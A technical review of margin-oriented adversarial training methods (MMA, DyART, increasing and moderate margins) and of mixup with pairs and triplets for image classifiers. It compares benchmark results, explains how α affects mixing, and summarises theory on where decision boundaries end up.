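Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, by Ding and colleagues, sets a separate attack size for each image. It runs PGD on each correctly classified image, using the size stored from the previous epoch. If the attack changes the predicted label, MMA searches back along the line to the original image for the point where it crosses the decision boundary. Otherwise, it searches further out along the same line. If the crossing point is closer than the target distance, MMA trains the network on that point with cross-entropy, which raises the true class's score there and pushes the boundary outwards. It trains on misclassified images with ordinary cross-entropy.

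Ordinary adversarial training uses the same attack size $\epsilon$ for every image. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) groups adversarial training with Lipschitz constraints and noise as a way to enlarge margins. Paiton and colleagues measured larger distances to the boundary after adversarial training. The changes needed to cross it became noticeable to people from about the twentieth-nearest direction, whereas with plain training they were still hard to see at the fiftieth.

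For a single image, however, an adversarial training update can bring the boundary closer. Suppose the logit margin falls linearly from 1 at the image to 0 at a distance of 2 and −1.5 at a distance of 5. An update with $\epsilon = 5$, which targets the margin at distance 5, might raise it there to −0.7 but lower it at the image to 0.3. The adversarial loss improves, but the margin now reaches zero at a distance of 1.5 instead of 2.

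Ding and colleagues proved what such an update does in each case:

- If $\epsilon$ equals the image's distance to the boundary, reducing the adversarial loss increases that distance.
- If $\epsilon$ is smaller, it increases a lower bound on the distance. In the example, the logit margin is at least 0.5 up to a distance of 1. Training with $\epsilon = 1$ extends the region where this holds, and the boundary must lie outside that region.
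- If $\epsilon$ is larger, it increases only an upper bound, so the distance itself can shrink.

These statements apply to a loss based on the logit margin, and the argument for cross-entropy is approximate. They imply that a large fixed $\epsilon$ will fail early in training, when most images are close to the boundary, which is consistent with the experiments. With a fixed size of 24/255, adversarial training did little better than guessing. When the researchers instead increased the size gradually from zero over 50 epochs, it reached 58.36% accuracy on clean images and 41.13% under attacks of 8/255.

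Another experiment tracked the $l_2$ distances of 500 training images from the decision boundary. Adversarial training with $\epsilon = 2.5$ mostly widened the margins of images that were already easy to classify. It left 37.8% of the images within 0.05 of the boundary, while some others ended up more than 2.5 away. After MMA training with a target margin of 3, only 20.4% were within 0.05.

In the main comparison, MMA with a target of 32/255 came within 1 point of adversarial training at 8/255 in clean accuracy. Under attacks of 8/255, MMA had an accuracy of 47.18% and adversarial training 46.47%. Under attacks of 16/255, MMA had 18.91% and adversarial training 12.33%. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for the original and the altered image, did better than MMA under attacks of 8/255, with 52.92%.

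The attacks in this comparison were thorough but all of one kind. The researchers tested each image with ten PGD attacks on the network itself and 310 altered versions made to attack other networks. To check for gradient masking, they also ran SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients, on 100 test images. SPSA never succeeded on an image where PGD had failed.

### Conflicting updates and the soft boundary

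Xu and colleagues use the term conflicting dynamics for updates that move the boundary closer to some of the most exposed images. To measure how much DyART reduces this, they compared single updates on one batch of CIFAR-10 images, starting from a network with plain training. An adversarial training update moved the boundary closer to 29.2% of the correctly classified images within 4/255 of it, compared with 15.3% for a DyART update.

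An exact search for the nearest boundary point is too slow for training, because every step needs a gradient for each rival class. DyART therefore replaces the highest rival logit with a smooth combination of all the rivals:

$$\phi_{\text{soft}}(x) = z_y - \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_{j \ne y} e^{\beta z_j}$$

The soft boundary is the set of points where the soft logit margin is zero. With $\beta = 5$, the value used in the experiments, the cat photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has a soft logit margin of 0.999, close to its ordinary margin of 1. If dog and fox both had a logit of 1, the soft margin would be 0.861. The soft margin is never larger than the ordinary margin, and with ten classes it is smaller by at most $\ln 9 / 5$, or about 0.44.

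The soft boundary therefore always lies on the image's side of the real one, so the image's distance to the soft boundary is a lower bound on its distance to the real one. Each search step needs only one gradient, however many classes there are, which makes DyART practical.

Xu and colleagues used AutoAttack to compare several methods on CIFAR-10 with a large residual network (WRN-28-10). GAIRAT is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images on which an attack can fool the classifier in fewer steps.

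| Training | Unaltered images | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

DyART scores about 1.5 points higher than adversarial training at 8/255, with almost the same clean accuracy. It beats TRADES by only 0.4 points at 8/255 and falls slightly behind it at 16/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, DyART has the best results of the four methods tested, with 49.71% accuracy on clean images and 18.02% at 8/255, compared with 48.09% and 16.46% for adversarial training.

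MMA is 9 points behind adversarial training at 8/255, although the two were about equal in the tests by Ding and colleagues. The stronger attack may explain part of the difference, but the networks and training recipes also differed, so we can't tell from these results how much each change contributed.

Weighting images by a poor estimate of the margin can make a classifier less robust than not weighting them at all. GAIRAT estimates the margin by counting attack steps, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 15 points below that of adversarial training, which ignores margins. MAIL weights images by their logit margins. Combined with TRADES, it reached 50.14% robust accuracy, about 4 points less than TRADES alone.

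Network size and training data also matter a great deal. With extra images from a generative model, DyART reached 63.89% accuracy at 8/255 and 93.69% on unaltered images. Brooks and colleagues trained a smaller DyART network without the extra images or the original's weight averaging, and it reached 33.24%.

For comparison, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that tracks benchmark results, lists 71.1%, 70.7% and 66.1% as the top scores from the RobustBench leaderboard for this dataset and attack size. All three come from WRN-70-16, a much larger network. The page has only three entries, so the actual record may be higher. These scores could also fall, because an attack can only set an upper limit on robust accuracy, which is why RobustBench invites researchers to submit stronger attacks.

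### Letting each margin grow

*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) starts with a small radius around every training image. After each epoch, a PGD attack searches within that radius for a point the network misclassifies. If it finds none, the radius grows by a fixed step. If it finds one, the method locates where the attack crossed the decision boundary and shrinks the radius to the average of its old value and the distance to that crossing. The network trains on the original images and those crossing points.

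The radii should stop growing when those of different classes meet. In the example of the red and blue dots, whose circles are 8 cm apart, the radii of the innermost dots would grow to about 4 cm. The loss then holds the boundary in place. At a boundary point between two classes, altered samples from each class pull the network towards that class's label. Their combined loss is lowest when the two probabilities are equal, as they already are on the boundary. This argument requires the altered samples from both classes to be spread over the boundary in the same way, which may not be true of real data.

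The paper compares the method with MMA and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under $l_2$. The number after each method in the table is its maximum training distance, and the last three columns show accuracy under 100-step PGD.

| Training | Unaltered images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.92% | 0.98% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 0.5 | 89.10% | 65.61% | 33.23% | 11.29% |
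| Adversarial training, 1.0 | 83.25% | 66.69% | 46.11% | 26.16% |
| Adversarial training, 2.0 | 71.05% | 59.80% | 47.92% | 35.39% |
| MMA, 1.0 | 88.02% | 66.19% | 37.80% | 15.61% |
| MMA, 3.0 | 82.11% | 64.25% | 47.61% | 33.48% |
| Increasing margins, 1.0 | 89.35% | 65.30% | 37.08% | 17.73% |
| Increasing margins, 3.0 | 88.07% | 66.13% | 41.07% | 23.09% |

Increasing-margin training is the least sensitive to the maximum distance. Tripling it lowers clean accuracy by only 1.3 points, compared with 5.9 for MMA. But MMA gains more robustness from the increase, and with a maximum of 3 it clearly outperforms increasing-margin training under attacks of 1.0 and 1.5. The paper's claim that increasing-margin training outperforms MMA on CIFAR-10 is based on a comparison with MMA at a maximum of 1. These results also lack an AutoAttack test, although the paper reports that an SPSA check found no gradient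 masking.

The paper also argues that MMA overestimates margins. On lung scans of patients with and without COVID-19, about a sixth of the training images had an estimated margin above 30, yet accuracy on test images fell to zero under attacks of size 30. Some of that difference may come from comparing training images with test images. An overestimate is still plausible, because MMA searches along a single direction and can miss a closer part of the decision boundary in another.

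### What larger margins cost in clean accuracy

All the defended networks in the $l_2$ comparison are less accurate on unaltered images than the network with plain training, and the drop grows quickly with the training distance. Doubling the attack size used in adversarial training from 1 to 2 lowers clean accuracy by 12 points. It raises accuracy under attacks of size 1.0 by less than 2 points and lowers accuracy under attacks of size 0.5 by 7. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) notes that robustly trained networks remain much less accurate under attack than on ordinary inputs.

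One reason is that the zones to be kept clear around images of different classes can overlap. If training required a clearance of 5 cm around both circles of dots, the two zones would overlap in the middle of the 8 cm gap, and points there would have to be both red and blue. The increasing-margin paper shows this problem with two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. When the perturbation size used in adversarial training was about equal to the distance between the classes, the boundary ended up far from most points of one class instead of near the middle.

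*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) argues that a fixed attack size makes many margins larger than necessary. For an image near the boundary, a large change can produce a training example that lies among ordinary images of another class. The network then bends its boundary around that example and misclassifies some of its neighbours. In the paper's experiments, raising the attack size brought diminishing gains in robustness, while clean accuracy kept falling.

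The remedy is to sort the correctly classified images by distance to the boundary. The nearest 40% get a small attack size, the next 30% a medium one and the rest a large one, while misclassified images get no attack. Measuring every distance takes too long, so the method sorts by the highest logit instead and uses sizes of 5/255, 10/255 and 15/255. The highest logit is a rough substitute for distance because it also depends on the scale of the logits. A second loss term keeps the logits for unaltered images close to those of a teacher, a network already adversarially trained at 6/255.

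The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.50% | 52.69% | 47.67% |
| TRADES | 81.57% | 52.90% | 48.33% |
| Moderate margins | 85.32% | 55.58% | 48.49% |

Moderate margins give 1.8 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training. The gain in robustness is 2.9 points under PGD but only 0.8 under AutoAttack. Liang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each network by its robust accuracy on the test set, which makes the 0.8-point gain hard to trust. On SVHN, their method had 2.2 points more clean accuracy than TRADES but 1.3 points less under AutoAttack.

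The case for moderate margins is therefore mainly about clean accuracy. It doesn't conflict with DyART's priority for exposed images, because DyART also trains at each image's own boundary point and so never changes an image by much more than its current margin. The right margin depends on the attacks the classifier will face. If they are small, training for large ones lowers clean accuracy and can even reduce robustness to the small ones.

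## Training on mixed pairs and triplets

Unlike a margin penalty, mixup leaves the loss function alone and changes only the training data.

### The procedure for pairs

Zhang and colleagues replace every batch of training samples with a mixed batch of the same size:

1. Copy the batch and shuffle the copy, which gives every sample a random partner.
2. Draw a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution.
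3. Average each input with its partner, multiplying the first by λ and the second by 1 − λ.
4. Average the two one-hot labels with the same weights.
5. Compute the cross-entropy between the network's prediction for the mixed input and the mixed label, and update the network.

The next batch gets a new shuffle and a new λ. In PyTorch, the method takes four lines:

```
lam = np.random.beta(alpha, alpha)
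partner = torch.randperm(len(x))
z = model(lam * x + (1 - lam) * x[partner])
loss = lam * F.cross_entropy(z, y) + (1 - lam) * F.cross_entropy(z, y[partner])
```

The last line weights two ordinary cross-entropy losses by λ and 1 − λ instead of building the mixed label. This gives the same result because cross-entropy is linear in the label.

Suppose λ is 0.7, the first image is a cat and its partner is a dog. A pixel with the value 200 in the cat photograph and 100 in the dog photograph becomes 170, and the label becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0) for cat, dog and fox. If the network gives the cat a probability of $p$ and the dog the rest, the loss is

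$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$$

The slope of the loss is $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = 0.7$. The loss is 0.61 there, 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 1.39 at $p = 0.99$. Any probability on fox leaves less for the other two classes and raises the loss.

For a general λ, the loss is lowest when the cat's logit exceeds the dog's by $\ln(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$. This difference is zero at λ = 0.5, so the target decision boundary passes through the midpoint between the two photographs. A network may not be able to meet this target for every pair, for instance when the midpoint between a cat and a dog lies close to a photograph of a fox.

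### What α does

A Beta(α, α) distribution is symmetric, so each image contributes half on average for any α. The value of α affects how often one image contributes much more than the other.

| α | Lesser image has at least 10% of the weight | Mix is between 40:60 and 60:40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% of mixes | 4% of mixes |
| 0.2 | 33% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 57% |

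As α approaches zero, mixup approaches ordinary training. At α = 1, every mixing weight is equally likely. As α grows without limit, every mix approaches equal parts of each sample.

Zhang and colleagues found that on ImageNet, mixup with α between 0.1 and 0.4 improved on plain training, while large values led to underfitting. At α = 0.2, one of the two photographs has a weight below 0.1 in two thirds of the mixed images, so the network still trains mostly on nearly ordinary pictures. They used α = 1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

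Much larger values helped when many of the training labels were wrong. Of the four values the researchers tried, 8 worked best when 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were replaced at random, and 32 worked best when 50% or 80% were replaced. They attribute this to strong mixing moving the training inputs far from the original images, which makes individual wrong labels harder to memorise.

### Why the labels have to be mixed too

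Mixing only images of the same class removes the benefit. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. At the better of two weight decay strengths for each method, the test error was 5.18% for plain training, 4.24% for mixup and 5.23% for mixing within each class. A blend of two cat images still has the label (1, 0, 0), so the training contains no soft labels and sets no target for points between cats and dogs.

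Another variant helps separate these two explanations. It mixed images from all classes but gave each blend the one-hot label of the image with the larger weight. The target boundary was again at the midpoint, but the label switched from cat to dog abruptly instead of gradually. The error was 5.17%, practically the same as with plain training. In this experiment, then, a midpoint target without gradual labels did not noticeably improve accuracy.

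Soft labels that ignore the mixing weight weren't enough either. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the probability from the true class to the others, gave error rates of 5.02% with unmixed images and 4.98% with mixed ones. These results cover only one network and one dataset, but they suggest that mixup's gain in accuracy depends on labels that change along with the image.

Two similar methods appeared in 2017 and 2018. Between-class learning, by Tokozume, Ushiku and Harada, mixes samples of two different classes in a random ratio and trains the network to predict the ratio. SamplePairing, by Inoue, averages two images and keeps only the first one's label. Each pair is equally likely to appear in either order, so over many batches the average target is still an even split.

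### Training only on midpoints

In *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied the extreme case in which λ is always 1/2. They showed that this version can learn features that plain training misses.

A hypothetical example shows why. Cats have two features, ears and whiskers, whose strengths add up to 1 in every photograph. One cat has ears of strength 0.9 and whiskers of 0.1, and another has the reverse. The network's cat logit is 10 times the strength of the ears and does not depend on the whiskers, so the two cats score 9 and 1. Dogs have two features of their own, whose strengths also add up to 1. The dog logit gives each of these a weight of 5, so every dog scores 5. Each animal's logit for the other class is zero.

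This network classifies every cat and dog correctly, and plain training can reduce its loss towards zero just by scaling up the weights. It does badly on midpoints between a cat and a dog. Half of the first cat plus half of a dog has a cat logit of 4.5 and a dog logit of 2.5, so the cat probability is 0.88. With the second cat, the logits are 0.5 and 2.5, and the probability is 0.12. The target is 0.5 in both cases, so the loss is 1.13, while the minimum possible is 0.69. If the cat logit gives both features a weight of 5, every cat has a cat logit of 5, and the cat and dog logits are equal at every midpoint. The loss on midpoints therefore penalises a network for relying on the ears alone.

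Chidambaram and colleagues point out that plain training of a linear classifier on such data doesn't actually get stuck on one feature. Their main theorems are about a two-layer convolutional network and rest on strong assumptions:

- Each image consists of patches. A few carry the two features of the image's class, and the rest carry faint traces of other classes' features.
- The number of classes $k$ is large, and the number of values in each patch grows at least as fast as $k^{20}$. The researchers say that only the relationships between these sizes matter and that the exponents are larger than necessary.
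- Training uses gradient descent on the whole dataset at once.

Under these conditions, both methods very probably end up classifying every training image correctly. With plain training, the network learns exactly one feature for almost every class, while with midpoint mixup it learns both features for every class. A feature counts as learned if the network still gives the right answer when the other feature is blanked out.

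The difference starts with the random initial weights, which give one feature a slight advantage. The network's activation function amplifies this advantage. Under plain training, once the stronger feature is enough to classify the images, the gradient becomes too weak for the weaker one to catch up. Midpoint mixup keeps the loss high until the weaker feature has caught up.

The theorems don't show that midpoint mixup has better test accuracy. One feature is enough to classify new images from the same source perfectly, so the second matters only if the first is missing from the test images. To test this, Chidambaram and colleagues attached a second picture to every training image. The second picture came from a different class, which was fixed for each label, so it also predicted the label. In the test images, the second picture was blank. The table shows the test errors of a ResNet-18, averaged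 over five runs.

| Training | FASHION-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 16.55% | 27.77% | 69.28% |
| Midpoint mixup | 14.84% | 22.29% | 53.61% |
| Mixup with α = 1 | 9.66% | 18.52% | 53.42% |

Midpoint mixup beats plain training, most clearly on CIFAR-100, which has the most classes and so comes closest to the theorems' assumptions. Ordinary mixup does at least as well as midpoint mixup on all three datasets and much better on two. The theorems therefore cover a version of mixup that is easier to analyse but less accurate than the usual one.

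Midpoints are easier to analyse because a network with equal scores can match every target exactly. If every cat and every dog scores $s$, the cat's lead in a mix is $(2\lambda - 1)s$, which is linear in λ, while the target lead, $\ln(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$, is not. Both are zero at λ = 1/2 for any $s$, but no single $s$ makes them equal over a range of mixing weights.

### From lines to triangles

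Mixing three images requires three weights that add up to 1. The weights usually come from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to any number of weights. With weights of 0.5 for a cat, 0.3 for a dog and 0.2 for a fox, each pixel of the mixed image is the weighted sum of the three corresponding pixels, and the label is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). As with pairs, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the weights.

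Images of a cat, a dog and a fox form the corners of a triangle in input space. Mixing them in pairs produces only points on the sides, while mixing all three also fills the interior, evenly if the Dirichlet parameter α is 1. At the centre, every weight is 1/3 and the target is equal logits for the three classes. Three lines from the centre to the midpoints of the sides divide the triangle into equal areas, one for each class. Along each line, two classes tie for the largest weight. Mixing in pairs determines the target boundary only at the midpoints of the sides. If two of the three images are cats, their weights add up, and the target is a tie wherever the third image has a weight of 1/2.

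More images also make each blend less like any real photograph. With α = 1 and $K$ images, the largest weight averages

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

At α = 1, the largest weight in a mix averages 0.75 for pairs, 0.61 for triplets and 0.34 for eight images. A smaller α counteracts this dilution. For example, one image has more than half of the weight in 75% of triplets at α = 1, and in about 93% at α = 1/3.

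A weighted average of training images always lies inside their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all, so mixing adds training targets only inside the hull, however many images are combined. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) reports that every test image in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lies outside the hull of its training set. For CIFAR-10, the distance to the hull is between 1% and 27% of the hull's diameter. The effect of mixing on test images therefore depends on how the network extrapolates beyond the hull.

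### Whether a third image helps

Mixup as published mixes pairs of samples. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues also mixed three or more samples, with weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. They report that this took more computation and brought no further gain, but they give no figures. The evidence in favour of triplets comes from later work.

Jeong, Cha and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison in *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation*. They averaged three or five images with Dirichlet weights and compared the test error with that of ordinary mixup.

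| Dataset and network | Plain training | Pairs | Three or more | Images and α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-200 | 3.85% | 3.09% | 2.90% | 5, α = 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-110 | 19.85% | 18.92% | 18.60% | 3, α = 1/3 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-200 | 16.45% | 15.63% | 15.07% | 3, α = 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 23.68% | 22.58% | 21.88% | 3, α = 1/3 |

On three further networks trained on CIFAR-100, the extra images lowered the error by 0.75 to 1.61 points compared with pairs, with a small increase in training time. On one of these networks, training took 1.14 times as long as plain training with the extra images and 1.04 times as long with pairs. On the other two, it took 1.02 times as long with either method.

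Mixing more than two images did better in all seven comparisons, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the number of images and α vary from row to row, which suggests some tuning. The results also don't include the spread between runs, so the smallest differences, of 0.2 and 0.3 points, are weak evidence. The 0.7-point difference on ImageNet is more convincing.

*GeMix* (Carlesso, Patulea and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs with triplets on chest scans from three classes: COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. The results were mixed. Each triplet blended one scan from each class, with weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's parameter was 2 for a randomly chosen class and 1 for the others, so the chosen class's scan made up half of the blend on average. Each network trained on 24,000 real scans, either alone or with 30,000 mixed ones. The table shows the F1 score,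 which combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the classes.

| Network | Real scans only | With pairs | With triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.884 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.919 | 0.899 | 0.914 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.902 | 0.898 | 0.896 |

Triplets beat pairs on one of the three networks and never beat the real scans alone. Carlesso and colleagues conclude that pixel mixing tends to harm training on medical images because the blends are anatomically impossible, although pairs helped ResNet-50. Training lasted only five epochs, which gives mixup little time to have an effect. Without any real scans, the F1 score fell to 0.54–0.60 for pairs and 0.48–0.51 for triplets.

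Beckham, Honari and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Mixup Resynthesis*, tested larger groups in auto-encoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. They mixed the codes of several images and trained the network so that the result decoded into a realistic picture. They then measured how well a linear classifier could predict an image's class from its code. On SVHN, with codes of 256 numbers, accuracy rose from 71.5% with pairs to 73.3% with triplets and 75.7% with groups of eight. On CIFAR-10, with codes of the same size, accuracy was 54.2% with pairs, 54.9% with triplets and 53.1% with groups of eight, the same as without mixing. On MNIST, triplets did slightly worse than pairs. The method doesn't mix labels, so these results are only weak evidence of how triplets would work in training a classifier.

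### Mixing many images inside the network

In *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples*, Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues (2023) argue that mixing large groups of images fails because of where the mixing happens. Their method, MultiMix, passes 128 images through the network separately and mixes their feature vectors just before the last layer. It creates 1,000 mixtures per batch, each a weighted average of all 128 vectors. Only the last layer processes the mixtures, so training on ImageNet runs at 1,160 images per second, compared with 1,170 for plain training.

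With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy was 76.32% with plain training, 77.50% with mixed pairs of feature vectors and 78.81% with MultiMix. On CIFAR-100, an 18-layer network reached 76.69%, 80.00% and 81.82%, respectively. Part of the gain comes from creating more mixtures per batch. Increasing only the number of vectors in each mixture, from 2 to 128, added between 1 and 1.8 points.

Venkataramanan and colleagues got better results by mixing in deeper layers, while Zhang and colleagues had earlier found the opposite. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, mixing pairs near the last layer gave an error of 5.15% on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.24% for mixing the images. The disagreement may come from the different datasets, the different numbers of mixtures per batch, or MultiMix's use of ordinary image mixup on half of its batches.

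Mixing features gives less control over the decision boundary than mixing images does. The last layer is linear, so the logits of mixed features are the weighted average of the original logits. The loss therefore affects how the scores of real images compare with each other but sets no target for points between them in input space.

### Pasting instead of averaging

Images can also be combined without overlapping. CutMix, a widely used alternative to mixup, pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. Jeong and colleagues extended it to more images. On CIFAR-100, using five images lowered the error of PyramidNet-110 from 17.97% to 16.95%. On ImageNet, the error rose from 21.40% with CutMix to 21.62% with three images and 22.58% with nine. They attribute the increase to patches that show only background, which make the label wrong. When they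 chose the patches by visual prominence, the error stayed between 21.4% and 21.7% for three to seven images.

In *TreemapMix*, Bassam, Garbers and colleagues (2026) shrink whole images to fit into rectangles with Dirichlet-distributed areas, which avoids cutting out the object. They tested two losses on ImageNet with four small vision transformers. With four images and ordinary soft labels, accuracy was 0.4 to 1.3 points higher than with mixup, and the calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from around 8 points to between 1 and 2.3. With six images and a loss that ranks the classes by area, accuracy was 0.9 to 1.8 points higher than with mixup, but calibration was much worse than with soft labels.

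The number of images alone doesn't explain these gains. On the largest network, RICAP, an older method that combines four cropped images, reached 79.13%, while CutMix reached 81.23% with two images and TreemapMix with soft labels reached 81.22%. Preparing the data was 19.0% slower with four images and 25.6% slower with six than with ordinary changes to single images, though preparing the next batch while the graphics processor is busy may hide some of this delay.

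### Choosing the number of images and α

Pairs are the sensible starting point, with α = 0.2 for datasets like ImageNet and α = 1 for datasets like CIFAR. Once α is tuned, triplets are worth trying because they need only one more image per blend and hardly any extra training time. A Dirichlet parameter of 1/3 keeps most blends close to one of the three images. There is little reason to average more than three images in pixel space, since the only result for five images is an improvement of 0.19 points.

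The choice of α probably matters more than the number of images. Bassam and colleagues tested 3 to 10 images and α from 0.2 to 3, and found that accuracy depended more on α. Accuracy was highest with small values of α and about four images, and fell clearly once α exceeded 1. They ran each setting only once, and pasted images may behave differently from averaged ones.

Too much mixing leads to underfitting, but a high training loss isn't a sign of it, because a soft label keeps the loss above zero even when the prediction is perfect. For pairs of different classes, the lowest possible average loss is 0.23 at α = 0.2, 0.50 at α = 1 and 0.69 for midpoints. For triplets at α = 1, it is 0.83. Losses from runs with different settings are therefore not comparable, and the error on unmixed training images is a better guide. Zhang and colleagues found that this error rises with α while the gap between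 training and test performance narrows. Mixing is too strong when the training error rises by more than the gap narrows, which increases the error on held-out images.

Small networks reach that point first. On recordings of spoken commands, Zhang and colleagues saw the test error of LeNet, a small network, rise from 10.3% with plain training to 10.8% at α = 0.1 and 11.3% at α = 0.2. The error of the larger VGG-11 fell from 4.6% to 3.4% at α = 0.2. Bassam and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet. Their smallest transformer was 1.7 points less accurate with mixup than with ordinary changes to single images, but their largest was 0.6 points more accurate.

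If a network underfits, the first thing to try is a smaller α. Weaker weight decay can also help, because mixup already regularizes the network. On CIFAR-10, mixup's error was 4.24% with the weaker of two weight decay settings and 4.68% with the stronger, while plain training did better with the stronger one. Longer training is another option. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 200 epochs instead of 90, the error with mixup fell by about 1.2 points, while the error with plain training hardly changed. For the speech recordings, they trained on unmixed samples for the first five epochs, which sped up early learning.

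## Where mixing places the boundary, and when it misplaces it

Mixup's mixed labels call for a boundary midway between samples of different classes. Whether training puts it there depends on how flexible the classifier is, and on whether the mixed labels agree with each other and with the original labels. Even if the classifier scores both classes equally at every midpoint, the margin can still be narrow, because the boundary can pass closer to a sample at points off the lines that join the samples.

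### The ideal mixup classifier

*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives the classifier that minimises the mixup loss when its predictions can be any function of the input. At every point that mixing can reach, this classifier predicts the average label of all the mixed samples at that point.

From this they proved a result about margins for finite training sets. If class A has more than half of the weight in every mix that lands at a certain point, the ideal classifier assigns that point to A. In the example of the red and blue dots, the red dots lie between −1 and 1 and the blue dots between 9 and 11, measured in centimetres from the red centre towards the blue one. The midpoint of a red and a blue dot is therefore always between 4 and 6, so any mix that lands to the left of 4 contains more red than blue. This keeps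 the boundary at least 3 cm from both circles, whereas plain training can leave it 0.1 cm from one of them.

On a sheet of paper, the lines between the dots fill the gap, but with images, mixing reaches very little of the input space. About 1.25 billion lines join the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in pairs, yet almost every point in the 3,072-dimensional space is off all of these lines. The theorem doesn't cover such points, and an attack can move an input to them. The theorem therefore describes the boundary between samples but doesn't guarantee a larger input margin.

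Chidambaram and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking half-circles. With plain training, the network separated the moons almost entirely by their horizontal position. With mixup, the boundary curved between the moons, both at α = 1 and at α = 1,024, where practically every mix is a midpoint. The plots average ten runs, so the curve isn't due to one particular set of starting weights.

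Image networks also seem to learn the intermediate targets, at least for mixed training images. *Pushing Boundaries* (Fisher, Meng and Papyan, 2024) examined the last-layer features of a wide residual network and a vision transformer trained with mixup on FASHION-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Features of mixes of two images from the same class lined up with that class's weight vector. Features of mixes from different classes formed narrow channels along the decision boundary, with the most even mixes near the middle of each channel. After training without mixup, the features in the same region were scattered in no clear order.

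Fisher and colleagues derived a similar pattern mathematically, assuming that training can set the features freely and that the class weight vectors are evenly spread. The channels form a hexagon in the theory, but they stretch further out in some of the trained networks. As with margins between features, this regular arrangement doesn't guarantee a large distance in the image.

### Linear classifiers and the best boundary

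A linear classifier is much less flexible, and mixing may not change its boundary at all. Chidambaram and colleagues proved this for two classes when the boundary with the widest margin is equally far from every sample. Mixup then leads to the same boundary as gradient descent on the original samples, for any symmetric distribution of mixing weights. With $n$ samples from a single Gaussian distribution (a cloud with a bell-shaped density) in $d$ dimensions, the condition holds with probability at least $1 - 2/n$ if

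$$d > 10\,n \ln n + n - 1$$

This requires far more dimensions than samples. The 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would allow only 70 samples.

Oh and Yun (2023), in *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*, studied the opposite case, with many more samples than dimensions, and found a large difference. Their two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same covariance $\Sigma/\kappa$. A larger $\kappa$ makes both clouds tighter, so the classes overlap less. The boundary with the lowest possible error on new samples is perpendicular to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and Oh and Yun ask how many training samples a linear classifier needs to get close to that direction.

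With plain training, the number of samples needed to find the best boundary between the classes grows exponentially with $\kappa$, which measures how separable the classes are, whereas with mixup a number proportional to $\kappa^2$ is enough. Oh and Yun call the exponential growth the curse of separability, because the best boundary becomes harder to find as the classes become easier to separate.

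For example, let $\mu = (1, 1)$, and let the variances of the two coordinates be $2/\kappa$ and $0.5/\kappa$. The second coordinate is less noisy, so the best classifier gives it four times as much weight as the first, with $w = (0.5, 2)$. When the clouds are tight and samples are few, all the samples of a class lie close to its centre. Gradient descent then moves towards the widest margin, where $w$ points almost straight from one centre to the other. That direction, roughly $(1, 1)$, is 31° off the best one. Only samples from the edges of the clouds would reveal the error, and they become exponentially rare as $\kappa$ grows. Mixing a sample from each class puts new points near the boundary, where they help to determine its angle.

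In this example, the better boundary is closer to the samples. The distance from each class centre to the boundary is 1.41 for $w = (1, 1)$ and 1.21 for $w = (0.5, 2)$. So the result supports using mixup to find an accurate boundary, but it is evidence that mixup doesn't always push the boundary away from the samples.

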